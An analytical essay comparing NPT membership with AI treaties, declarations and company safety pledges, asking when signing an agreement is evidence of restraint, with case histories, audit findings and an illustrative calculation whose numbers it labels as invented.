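Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and bought a research reactor from France in the 1970s. Israel bombed the reactor in 1981, after which Iraq put much more effort into enriching uranium in secret. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site throughout the 1980s and checked the material Iraq had declared, while Iraq did other work in buildings they did not enter. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to turn its inspected reactor fuel into a weapon, but the Gulf War stopped it.

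Iraq's late turn to the inspected fuel is a small piece of evidence that safeguards had mattered. The fuel was its quickest source of bomb material, yet for years Iraq left it alone and spent heavily on slower methods. The most likely deterrent was the risk of detection. If so, the treaty made the attempt slower and more expensive without changing what Iraq wanted. Potter reports a consistent finding by the political scientist Philipp Bleek, that signing the NPT had no effect on whether states began weapons programmes but that members with programmes were less likely to complete them. The treaty is only one possible reason for this pattern, since the members that failed include Iraq, which lost a war.

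Libya had already tried to buy a bomb from China when it ratified the NPT in 1975. Membership gave it legitimate access to Soviet nuclear technology. From the late 1990s it bought enrichment equipment and a weapon design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and it gave everything up in December 2003 after secret talks with Britain and the United States. Peh and Park treat Libya's acceptance of intrusive inspections that year as a signal that its policy had really changed. This signal was more convincing than ratification, because a government still hiding equipment would have risked far more by admitting inspectors with wide access than by signing a treaty.

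South Korea is the clearest example of a state that joined the NPT while its weapons programme was running. It began seeking a nuclear weapon in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops from Asia and improving its relations with China. Washington pressed South Korea to ratify the treaty, partly by making loans for its nuclear industry depend on ratification. South Korea ratified in April 1975, while it was still negotiating for a French reprocessing plant. It suspended those negotiations in January 1976 and the weapons programme that December, under pressure from the United States, which had threatened its military aid and nuclear cooperation.

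South Korea was a member with an active programme for twenty months, and it ended the programme because of what the United States might do. These dates fit badly with Solingen's claim, reported by Potter, that South Korea chose to stay non-nuclear before it ratified. A researcher who saw only that South Korea ratified in 1975 and ended the programme in 1976 might conclude that the treaty had worked quickly, when American pressure was behind both.

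### Breaches that stay hidden

Iraq's official record as an NPT member was clean until 1991. Every judgement about compliance therefore depends partly on who was looking and what they chose to report.

Peh and Park, who would judge the treaty by the violations it exposes, divide detection into screening, monitoring and verification. By screening they mean continually assessing how risky each state is, which is broader than sorting members from outsiders. It begins with accession, because joining places burdens on a state and a refusal may reveal an interest in weapons, as they think it did for India and Pakistan. It continues as states accept or refuse further inspections. Monitoring collects data on declared activities, and verification investigates inconsistencies.

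The case histories suggest that joining the NPT is, on its own, a poor sign of whether a state wants nuclear weapons. Iraq and Libya sought them after joining, while Argentina and Brazil refused to join for decades and never built any. A state's willingness to accept close inspection is more informative, as Libya showed in 2003 when it agreed to give up its weapons programme and let inspectors in.

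Peh and Park's main evidence is North Korea, where IAEA samples revealed that the government had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. They also credit the agency with finding uranium particles at an undeclared site in Syria in 2008, although Israel had bombed the site the year before, so inspectors knew where to look. Under their standard, a clean record and an exposed violation both count as success, so the only failures are violations that nobody finds. They accept Iraq before 1991 as such a failure, but it came to light only because a war let inspectors in.

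Governments with good intelligence may know about a violation and say nothing, because revealing it could also expose their spies and satellites. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, whose work Peh and Park draw on, call this a "disclosure dilemma." The IAEA tries to reduce the problem by keeping such information confidential.

Carnegie and Carson also identify a more deliberate reason for silence. Exposing a violation helps if it brings enough pressure to stop the violator. If nothing will stop it, exposure may only frighten its neighbours into building weapons and persuade other governments that the rules are weak. A state that wants to protect the treaty then has a reason to hide the breach. American records fit this account fairly well. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and that they could not make it disarm. They feared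 that Arab states would seek their own bombs or Soviet protection, and that capable countries elsewhere would refuse to join the new NPT. President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one. The United States also kept quiet at times about programmes in India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. When it expected pressure to work, as with South Korea, it told other suppliers and leaked the story to newspapers.

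Recorded compliance can therefore be too high, by an amount that depends on whose breaches were hidden. Of those five countries, only Iraq belonged to the NPT, so the known concealment mostly hid nuclear programmes outside the treaty rather than breaches by members. Archives that are still closed may contain other cases. Concealment also distorts the evidence on pressure. If Washington tends to publicise the programmes it expects to stop, the public record will contain too many successes, which is the opposite of the bias Miller found in the record of sanctions.

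Officials' motive for hiding Israel's bomb is indirect evidence about constraint. They would have had much less to fear from publicity if they had believed that other governments did not want nuclear weapons. They evidently thought that some of those governments were holding back on condition that others did too. They may have been wrong, but they had better information than most outsiders and were not writing for the public.

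### Iran, still a member

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 under the Shah, and the revolutionary government that took power in 1979 stayed in the treaty. According to the IAEA and Western governments, it also ran an organised weapons programme until 2003, although Iran has always said that its nuclear work is peaceful. As Peh and Park note, Iranian opposition groups, rather than the IAEA, revealed the secret facilities at Natanz and Arak in August 2002, and inspectors then confirmed that they existed. The UN did not impose its first sanctions until 2006.

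The treaty may have partly constrained Iran after 2003. Iran appears to have stopped the work that had no civilian explanation but continued to enrich uranium, which it could defend as its right under Article IV. A government that ignored the treaty would not have needed that distinction. But the United States also invaded Iraq in 2003 over alleged weapons programmes, and fear of the same treatment would explain Iran's decision equally well. Enrichment also kept the option of a bomb open and shortened the time needed to make one.

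In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. By the IAEA's figures, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for ten bombs. An Associated Press report of November 2026, carried by Naharnet as *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, adds that inspectors have been unable to check the stockpile since the attack and do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the bombing. A law of July 2025 suspended Iran's cooperation with the agency, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026).

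Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the war also damaged nuclear facilities. In June, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war, but the 60 days they had set aside to reach a final agreement ended on 17 August without one.

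Pressure to leave the treaty then grew. In September members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill to the body that sets parliament's agenda, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, the country's top security official, said the decision would depend on American behaviour. Iran still observed Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons, he said, but "we do not know what will happen in the future". By November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, was among those calling for a review of membership, according to Press TV's *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026).

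On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the IAEA, whose only inspections there in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Four days later the head of a parliamentary commission said that several bills to withdraw from the NPT were ready and awaiting a decision from the leadership (RIA Novosti, *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 2026). Iran was still a member that day, and its foreign ministry said it had not decided to leave (RT, *МИД Ирана*, 2026).

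Few NPT members have had both as strong a reason to want a bomb and as much of the material for one as Iran. We have no private record of why its leaders have stayed in the treaty. Their public statements are all partly messages to Washington, and a threat to withdraw is useful only until they carry it out. They may respect the treaty or the decree, fear that withdrawal would bring another attack, or hope to keep the diplomatic support of Russia and China. Since nobody outside Iran can say where the uranium is, Iran's membership is weak evidence even that it is complying.

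Iran's withdrawal from the NPT would not by itself show whether the treaty had constrained it. If Iran left and built a bomb, supporters of the treaty could say that membership had held it back until then, while critics could reply that the attacks had made it want weapons it had not wanted before. It would be more revealing if Iran left and still did not build a bomb, even though it was legally free to, because something other than its NPT commitment would then have to explain its restraint.

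## Existing AI agreements and pledges: who signed and what changed

Scholars still disagree about what the NPT has achieved, even after more than fifty years of inspections, leaks and opened archives. Most AI agreements date from 2023 or later, and hardly any give outsiders a right to inspect. The agreements come in three kinds. Binding treaties create legal duties for the states that ratify them. Political declarations are endorsed by governments without creating a legal duty. In company pledges, firms make promises, usually to a government or the public, about how they will build and release their own systems.

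Researchers know most about company pledges, because several teams have scored how well firms keep them. That evidence transfers only partly to states. A government can turn a firm's promise into law. California, for example, now requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). States have no such authority above them. A firm can also rewrite its policy whenever its managers choose, whereas a state that leaves a treaty usually has to give notice. And a government that gives up a weapon has to consider whether somebody will attack it, which a software company does not. But both firms and states are reluctant to hold back if they expect a rival to go ahead.

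### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and Israel. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including three from Council members.

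China, Russia and India have not signed. Eleven governments from outside the Council took part in the drafting, and six of those have not signed either: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

Under the convention, as the Council of Europe summarises it, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system and get enough information to challenge a decision that relied on one. Governments must assess risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and take steps to reduce them. But they need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover defence or most research. They can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them directly, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

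The EU declared that it would meet the convention's obligations concerning companies through the AI Act, which it had adopted in 2024, two years before ratifying. In this area, the convention therefore required almost no change from its only party, just as the NPT required almost none from Argentina and Brazil, which had already accepted inspections under other agreements. Officials worked on the convention and the AI Act during the same years, so the two may have influenced each other, but the EU did not need a treaty to regulate its own market.

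The United States signed the convention but has never ratified it, so the new government that took office four months after the signature, with different views on AI, did not inherit a commitment in force. The change of government therefore does not offer a chance to repeat Grieco and colleagues' test. A Conference of the Parties is supposed to review how well members carry out the convention, but it has almost nothing to compare because there is only one party.

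### The declaration on military AI

The United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. By that November, 47 states had endorsed it (Vergun 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*), and a year later the State Department listed 58, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The South China Morning Post noted China's absence, and Russia and India have not endorsed it either.

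The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, in the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that military AI must comply with international law and that its use must be accountable through a responsible human chain of command. States should also take "appropriate measures" to ensure responsible development and use, and try to minimise unintended bias and accidents. The declaration is neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework, as CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) points out.

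The laws of war already applied to every endorser, so repeating them in the declaration adds no obligation. The Pentagon had adopted principles for military AI in 2020 and revised its directive on autonomous weapons a month before the declaration appeared, so the United States was largely asking others to do what it had already decided to do. The declaration may require more of a government that had no such rules. But each government decides which measures are appropriate, and none has to report what it did, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them changed a weapons programme to comply.

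The list of endorsers looks like the result of screening. Libya and the Dominican Republic, which are not known for developing military AI, have joined, while China and Russia, America's main military rivals, have not. But China's absence is weak evidence of what it intends to build. It supported a broader call to action on military AI at a summit in The Hague in the same month that the United States released its own text, so it may have objected more to American leadership than to the content.

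### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act puts legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that these companies can use to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

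The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Euronews (2025) reported 26 at the start of August 2025, so any study of signatories will depend on which list it uses. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained of "overreach" in the rest, according to TechInformed. The major Chinese developers are absent.

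Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

Meta and the other companies that refused to sign the code must still obey the AI Act, but they have to prove their compliance in some other way. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The companies that refused are therefore in a very different position from India and Pakistan, which have no legal duty to follow the NPT. If Meta behaved just like the signatories, the reason might be that the same law applies to all of them. If it behaved worse, the code would be only one possible explanation, because a company that expects trouble with the rules has more reason to avoid signing.

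xAI's partial signature reveals more than most of the full ones because it shows which duties the company was willing to accept and which it resisted. It does not show that the safety chapter changed what xAI did. The same summer, the company replaced its draft safety framework with a final version that was weaker in several places.

There is little conduct to judge so far. In its general guidance on the code, the Commission accepts that signatories may need time to put some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, into practice.

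### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks for their most advanced models. Under the terms, as summarised by the law firm Freshfields, each company would set thresholds at which it considered a risk intolerable, and publish them before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined just before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20.

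A large company can easily publish a document, but withholding a profitable model is much harder, so that part of the promise is deep as written. However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. A cautious firm might set strict thresholds, while another could set one that it never expects to reach.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. At least four of them had done so before they signed the pledge, so for them it mostly confirmed an existing practice. Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks in 2023, Google DeepMind did so days before the Seoul summit, and Magic did so some months before it joined.

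The timing of the other companies' frameworks is better evidence of constraint. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI all released a framework or a draft in the days before the Paris summit. Some of them might have written one eventually, perhaps because they expected regulation, but they had no obvious reason to finish that week without the promise. The Seoul deadline seems to have affected at least when companies published.

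It had less effect on whether they did everything they had promised. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), which campaigns for accountability in the AI industry, reported that most of the original signatories had not fully met the commitment. Eight of the 20 had still published no framework by December: 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, IBM and Samsung. Stelling and colleagues name the first six.

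Stelling and colleagues also mention two prominent developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, that neither signed nor published a framework. By comparison, 12 of the 20 signatories published one. But Alibaba and DeepSeek are both Chinese, and none of the three Chinese signatories published a framework either. The difference may therefore have more to do with where a company is based than with the pledge, though there are too few companies to conclude much more than that.

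### What the audits measure

The two most detailed audits of company pledges can show how far companies comply, but not whether the pledges are the reason. Neither audit compares signatories with companies that refused to sign, or compares what companies did before and after signing.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier set of promises. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to accept eight commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. The researchers divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders try to make its models misbehave, and looked for public evidence on each company up to the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every indicator and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole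 team settled the rest.

The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent and Apple worst with 13. Scores were especially low for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, and companies may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret, so these scores probably understate what they do.

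Other scores overstate the pledges' effect. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, largely because many of them do not make systems that produce either. Those companies comply by default, as a country with no nuclear scientists does with the NPT. The eight companies that do make such systems averaged 84 per cent.

The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed that September. The two-month head start is unlikely to explain so large a gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to act after signing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. That would be a selection effect, similar to the finding that states with little to lose joined the NPT early. But the White House also approached the largest developers first,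 and large companies have more staff to write public reports.

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked for the safety organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks that companies published after Seoul. They gave each framework a score from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 weighted criteria, which were based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Wording such as "we may consider" earned lower marks than "we will". The median company scored 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

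The standard is deliberately demanding, and a low score does not mean that a company broke a promise. A company that adopted the best practice found in any framework on every criterion would score only 54 per cent. The researchers assessed documents rather than conduct, so a company that wrote a good framework but did little would score higher than a careful company that published less. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24 per cent.

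The sample leaves out the worst performers because it includes only companies that published a framework. If the eight signatories without one were scored as zero, the median would fall from 18 per cent to 10.5 per cent across all 20.

Eight companies appear in both audits.

| Company | White House commitments met (per cent) | Safety framework score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 | 33 |
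| Anthropic | 80 | 34 |
| Google | 77 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 73 | 18 |
| Amazon | 67 | 18 |
| Meta | 67 | 21 |
| Nvidia | 50 | 16 |
| Cohere | 43 | 8 |

The percentages in the two columns are not comparable, but the order of the companies is similar. OpenAI and Anthropic lead both lists, and Nvidia and Cohere are at the bottom. Because the two audits cover different promises and use different methods, the similar order probably reflects some lasting difference between the companies, such as their size or how seriously their leaders take the risks.

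Stelling and colleagues followed two companies over time, because both revised their frameworks during the study. Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety arguments through further testing. Under the new version, it "may" update them if it considers this necessary. It may also consider how little risk a model would add to what competitors' models already pose. xAI dropped a firm commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Its final framework of August 2025 also left out the draft's specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

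The changes at xAI look like a promise broken as soon as it became inconvenient, although the company may have decided that the draft thresholds were badly chosen. It gave no public explanation that would let outsiders tell which. Both revisions came after the companies had signed at Seoul, so they are evidence against the idea that signing keeps a firm from changing its standards. They do not show whether the standards would have been even lower if the companies had not signed.

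Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after pledging, what they have done about each commitment and which of those actions they would not have taken otherwise. Companies would have an incentive to exaggerate. An independent team could also apply the 30 indicators to what companies had published by June 2023 and to developers that never signed.

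### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The company would have to pause if a model became more capable before the matching safeguards were ready.

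Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic still commits to keeping its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do, but stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. The company also promised a public list of non-binding safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

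Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused to build safeguards and other companies did not, less careful developers would take the lead and the company would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

In its announcement, Anthropic also justified the new policy by saying that governments had acted slowly and that the evidence on risk was often ambiguous. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high, and by the time longer laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing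 so could trigger a pause.

That last argument bears on whether compliance is good evidence. When the same company makes the promise, runs the tests and stands to lose if they go badly, a clean record may mean only that it demanded strong proof before accepting a bad result. The IAEA's inspectors have their limits, but they do not work for the governments they inspect.

Critics doubted both the decision and the earlier promise. Williams and Freund think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a convincing warning because it is costly, whereas few people may notice if the company reports that the risk is too high and goes ahead anyway. They worry that other firms will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing more in return. They also object that Anthropic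 should be pushing harder for regulation if collective action is the problem, and that it will still largely be judging its own work.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, gave a more sympathetic but still worrying interpretation. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), he told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to move into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

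The old promise was never unconditional. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still understood the policy as binding, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct them. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and on balance they came to prefer an honest change to a promise Anthropic would not have kept, though they say the result depends on what Anthropic and its competitors do next.

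The earlier policy may still have constrained Anthropic in some respects. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, has emphasised how much effort it took to build the safeguards the old one required. If Anthropic would otherwise have released its models sooner or with weaker protection, the pledge changed its behaviour. However, Karnofsky is not a neutral source, and a company this concerned about risk might have built similar safeguards anyway.

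It is harder to show that the promise to pause had any effect. According to the public record, Anthropic withdrew it before it would have required a pause, so the company never broke it. NPT members can likewise leave the treaty before they test a weapon. Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments, which contain much the same promise, and nobody has the authority to decide whether its new policy is compatible with them.

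Anthropic was the first company to make such a promise, and the version of its framework before this change scored highest in Stelling and colleagues' audit. If pledges sort companies by their concern about risk, Anthropic should have been among the least likely to give way. It may have been just as concerned as before, but by its own account the drawbacks of acting on that concern alone had changed.

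Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Criticism has also continued. In November more than 1,000 people signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

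### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

Anthropic's argument that it could not hold back alone also applies to governments, and in 2026 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, began to discuss it. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that, after a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November.

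Their governments described the result differently. Trump said the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained such an agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

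Without an agreed text, nobody can say what would count as a breach. A human could be "involved" by choosing each target, by approving a list that a computer had drawn up, or by switching a system on. Neither government has accepted inspections, and the talks took place only weeks ago. It is also unclear how much either side conceded, because Presidents Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and generals have their own reasons to keep control of their forces. The incident channel is easier to assess, by whether the two governments use it when something goes wrong.

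On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They had been discussing the subject for 13 years. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

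The Geneva decision commits governments to negotiate but does not yet restrict any weapon, so a country that deploys autonomous weapons during the negotiations would not violate it. The negotiations may still influence governments before any treaty is agreed, as the prospect of the NPT may have influenced Sweden. To detect that influence, researchers would need to know what each military was planning before November 2026, and most of those plans are secret.

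## When joining an AI agreement would be evidence of restraint

Suppose that the United States and China signed a treaty limiting how powerful an AI system anyone may train. People would want to conclude that both countries will hold back, and that the treaty is the reason. If such a treaty attracts only governments that already meant to hold back, signing it is evidence for the first conclusion but not the second. The first might be enough for a general deciding how much to fear a rival, but a diplomat deciding whether a treaty is worth years of negotiation also needs to know whether it would change anyone's behaviour.

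### How far a signature should move an estimate

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Of 1,000 states, 300 will hold back from building some dangerous kind of AI whatever they sign, and 700 will race to build it. Without further information, a given state has a 30 per cent chance of holding back. An agreement then opens for signature, and 95 per cent of the restrained states sign it. If signing is easy and brings good publicity, 60 per cent of the racing states sign it too.

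The agreement now has 285 restrained members and 420 racing ones, so the chance that a member will hold back is 285 ÷ 705, or about 40 per cent. If members must admit inspectors and close some data centres, perhaps only 10 per cent of all racing states, or 70, will sign. The chance then rises to 285 ÷ 355, or about 80 per cent. The table also includes a third case, in which the terms are so burdensome that half of the restrained states stay out too.

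| | Easy terms | Costly terms | Terms that also deter restrained states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained states that sign | 285 | 285 | 150 |
| Racing states that sign | 420 | 70 | 70 |
| Chance that a signatory will hold back | 40 per cent | 80 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Chance that a non-signatory will hold back | 5 per cent | 2 per cent | 19 per cent |

How strongly a signature indicates restraint depends on how much more likely a restrained state is to sign than a racing one. A restrained state is about 1.6 times as likely to sign on easy terms (95 ÷ 60) and 9.5 times as likely on demanding terms. If both kinds of state are equally likely to sign, a signature is not evidence of restraint.

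So far, neither version of the agreement has changed what any state does. Now suppose that the easy version leads half of its 420 racing members to hold back. Then 495 of its 705 members, or 70 per cent, show restraint. That is still lower than the costly version's 80 per cent, even though the easy version has stopped 210 states from racing and the costly version has stopped none.

Nobody knows the real percentages for AI. The share of racing states that would sign is the hardest to estimate, because a government that plans to break an agreement has a strong incentive to hide that plan.

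### Several agreements reveal more than one

A single agreement can sort states only into members and non-members. Kaplow, in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, argues that several agreements of different strictness reveal much more. Suppose three states want a little, a moderate amount and a great deal of some policy. All three will join a weak agreement, so their membership does not distinguish them. If a moderate and a strict agreement are also on offer, the first state will join only the weak agreement, the second will also join the moderate one, and the third will join all three.

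Kaplow's example is nuclear safeguards. NPT members have 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but on average they have missed that deadline by almost ten years, and in 1995 only 55 per cent had a comprehensive agreement. States with little nuclear material can choose a small quantities protocol, which removes most declarations and inspections. A modified version, introduced in 2005, lets the IAEA check that the state qualifies. States can add the Additional Protocol to any of these. Kaplow counts seven combinations, including no agreement at all, and some states have chosen each of them. NPT members can therefore give inspectors very different access.

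Kaplow used 22 nuclear agreements to build the nonproliferation scores for his study of enforcement. The NPT ranked only in the middle for how much it revealed about a state's support. The scores measure support for these agreements, which is not quite the same as restraint. By 2010, for example, India scored higher than 36 other states despite having nuclear weapons.

He then looked at how other countries treated states that had or were seeking nuclear weapons between 1957 and 2001. Among pairs of countries where punishment was a realistic possibility, a target with a high score was about 9 percentage points less likely than one with a low score to face sanctions or the threat of them, and about 10 points less likely to have the other country consider attacking its nuclear facilities. NPT membership itself, however, was associated with more sanctions. The later book chapter *Enforcement*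 (2022) also finds that violators are less likely to face costly punishment if they have joined more of the surrounding agreements.

Kaplow's explanation is that when a violator belongs to many agreements, other governments think they can persuade it to comply, and that it would be less dangerous if they failed. If so, an agreement that only screens states could still affect events by changing how members treat one another. The evidence is fairly thin, since only 11 states faced sanctions or threats of this kind and only 15 pairs of countries account for all the attacks considered or made. When Kaplow counted only actual attacks, he found no significant relationship. A government planning to cheat could also exploit this leniency by joining a dozen minor agreements.

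AI agreements could sort states in the same way. Governments might sign separate commitments to report serious incidents, to let foreign experts test models before release, to declare where their large stocks of AI chips are, and to limit training under inspection. A government that accepted the first two but refused to declare its chips would show where its reluctance begins, much as xAI did by signing only one chapter of the EU's code. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends preparing modular agreements that governments could adopt quickly in a crisis, along with "red lines" agreed in advance. Modular agreements would make such patterns visible, but the patterns would be harder to interpret in a crisis, because frightened governments may sign everything and lose interest a year later.

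The state also has to give something up by taking the steps. A country with no AI developers could accept all four commitments and look more dedicated than the United States. One possible remedy, modeled on the modified small quantities protocol, is to offer simple terms to countries with few chips while keeping the right to check that they do have few.

### Five checks on a signature

Before treating a signature as evidence, a reader can ask five questions.

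1. **Could the state have done what the agreement forbids?** A country without the chips, engineers or money to train a leading model complies by default.
2. **Had it already stopped?** If so, the agreement did not cause the restraint, unless the government stopped in order to join. The date of the decision matters more than the date of the signature.
3. **What did joining cost?** A signature is good evidence only if a state that meant to race would probably have refused the terms.
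4. **Could anyone see a breach?** If nobody could, a racing state can sign safely and its clean record means little.
5. **Did the state hold back when temptation rose?** A rival's breakthrough or a war would give it a new reason to race. Restraint at such a time is the best evidence that the agreement matters, although fear of retaliation might explain it too.

A state that had permanently stopped racing before it joined can be a very safe partner, but its restraint isn't evidence that the agreement works. A state that was racing until it joined is better evidence of an effect. It is also a greater risk, because whatever made it race may return.

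The cost of joining can take several forms. Fearon's models describe a state trying to prove that it will fight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts them to a state that has gained a decisive lead in AI and wants to prove that it will not use the lead against a rival. Besides sunk costs and tied hands, the paper considers instalment costs, which a state continues to incur over time, and reducible costs, which it can partly recover later. Instalment costs seem well suited to a technology that changes quickly. A one-off cost is evidence of what a government wanted when it incurred it, whereas having to host inspectors every year gives a government that has changed its mind a reason to leave openly. The kind of restraint also matters, because a state could sincerely promise not to dominate its rivals with AI while building it as fast as possible.

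Inspection exposes secrets, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites Coe and Vaynman's view that this is a main reason arms control treaties fail. The paper still predicts that states would accept a fairly high risk of exposure in a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, because the benefit would be so large. That holds only for governments that believe superintelligence is dangerous. Accepting intrusive inspection would therefore be good evidence of restraint, but few governments may be willing to do so.

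### Wide membership or informative membership

Kaplow calls the NPT a victim of its own success, since nearly every state has joined and membership is therefore weak evidence about any one of them. Membership in an AI agreement could be stronger evidence if the terms were ones many states would refuse, but that would leave dangerous states outside the agreement.

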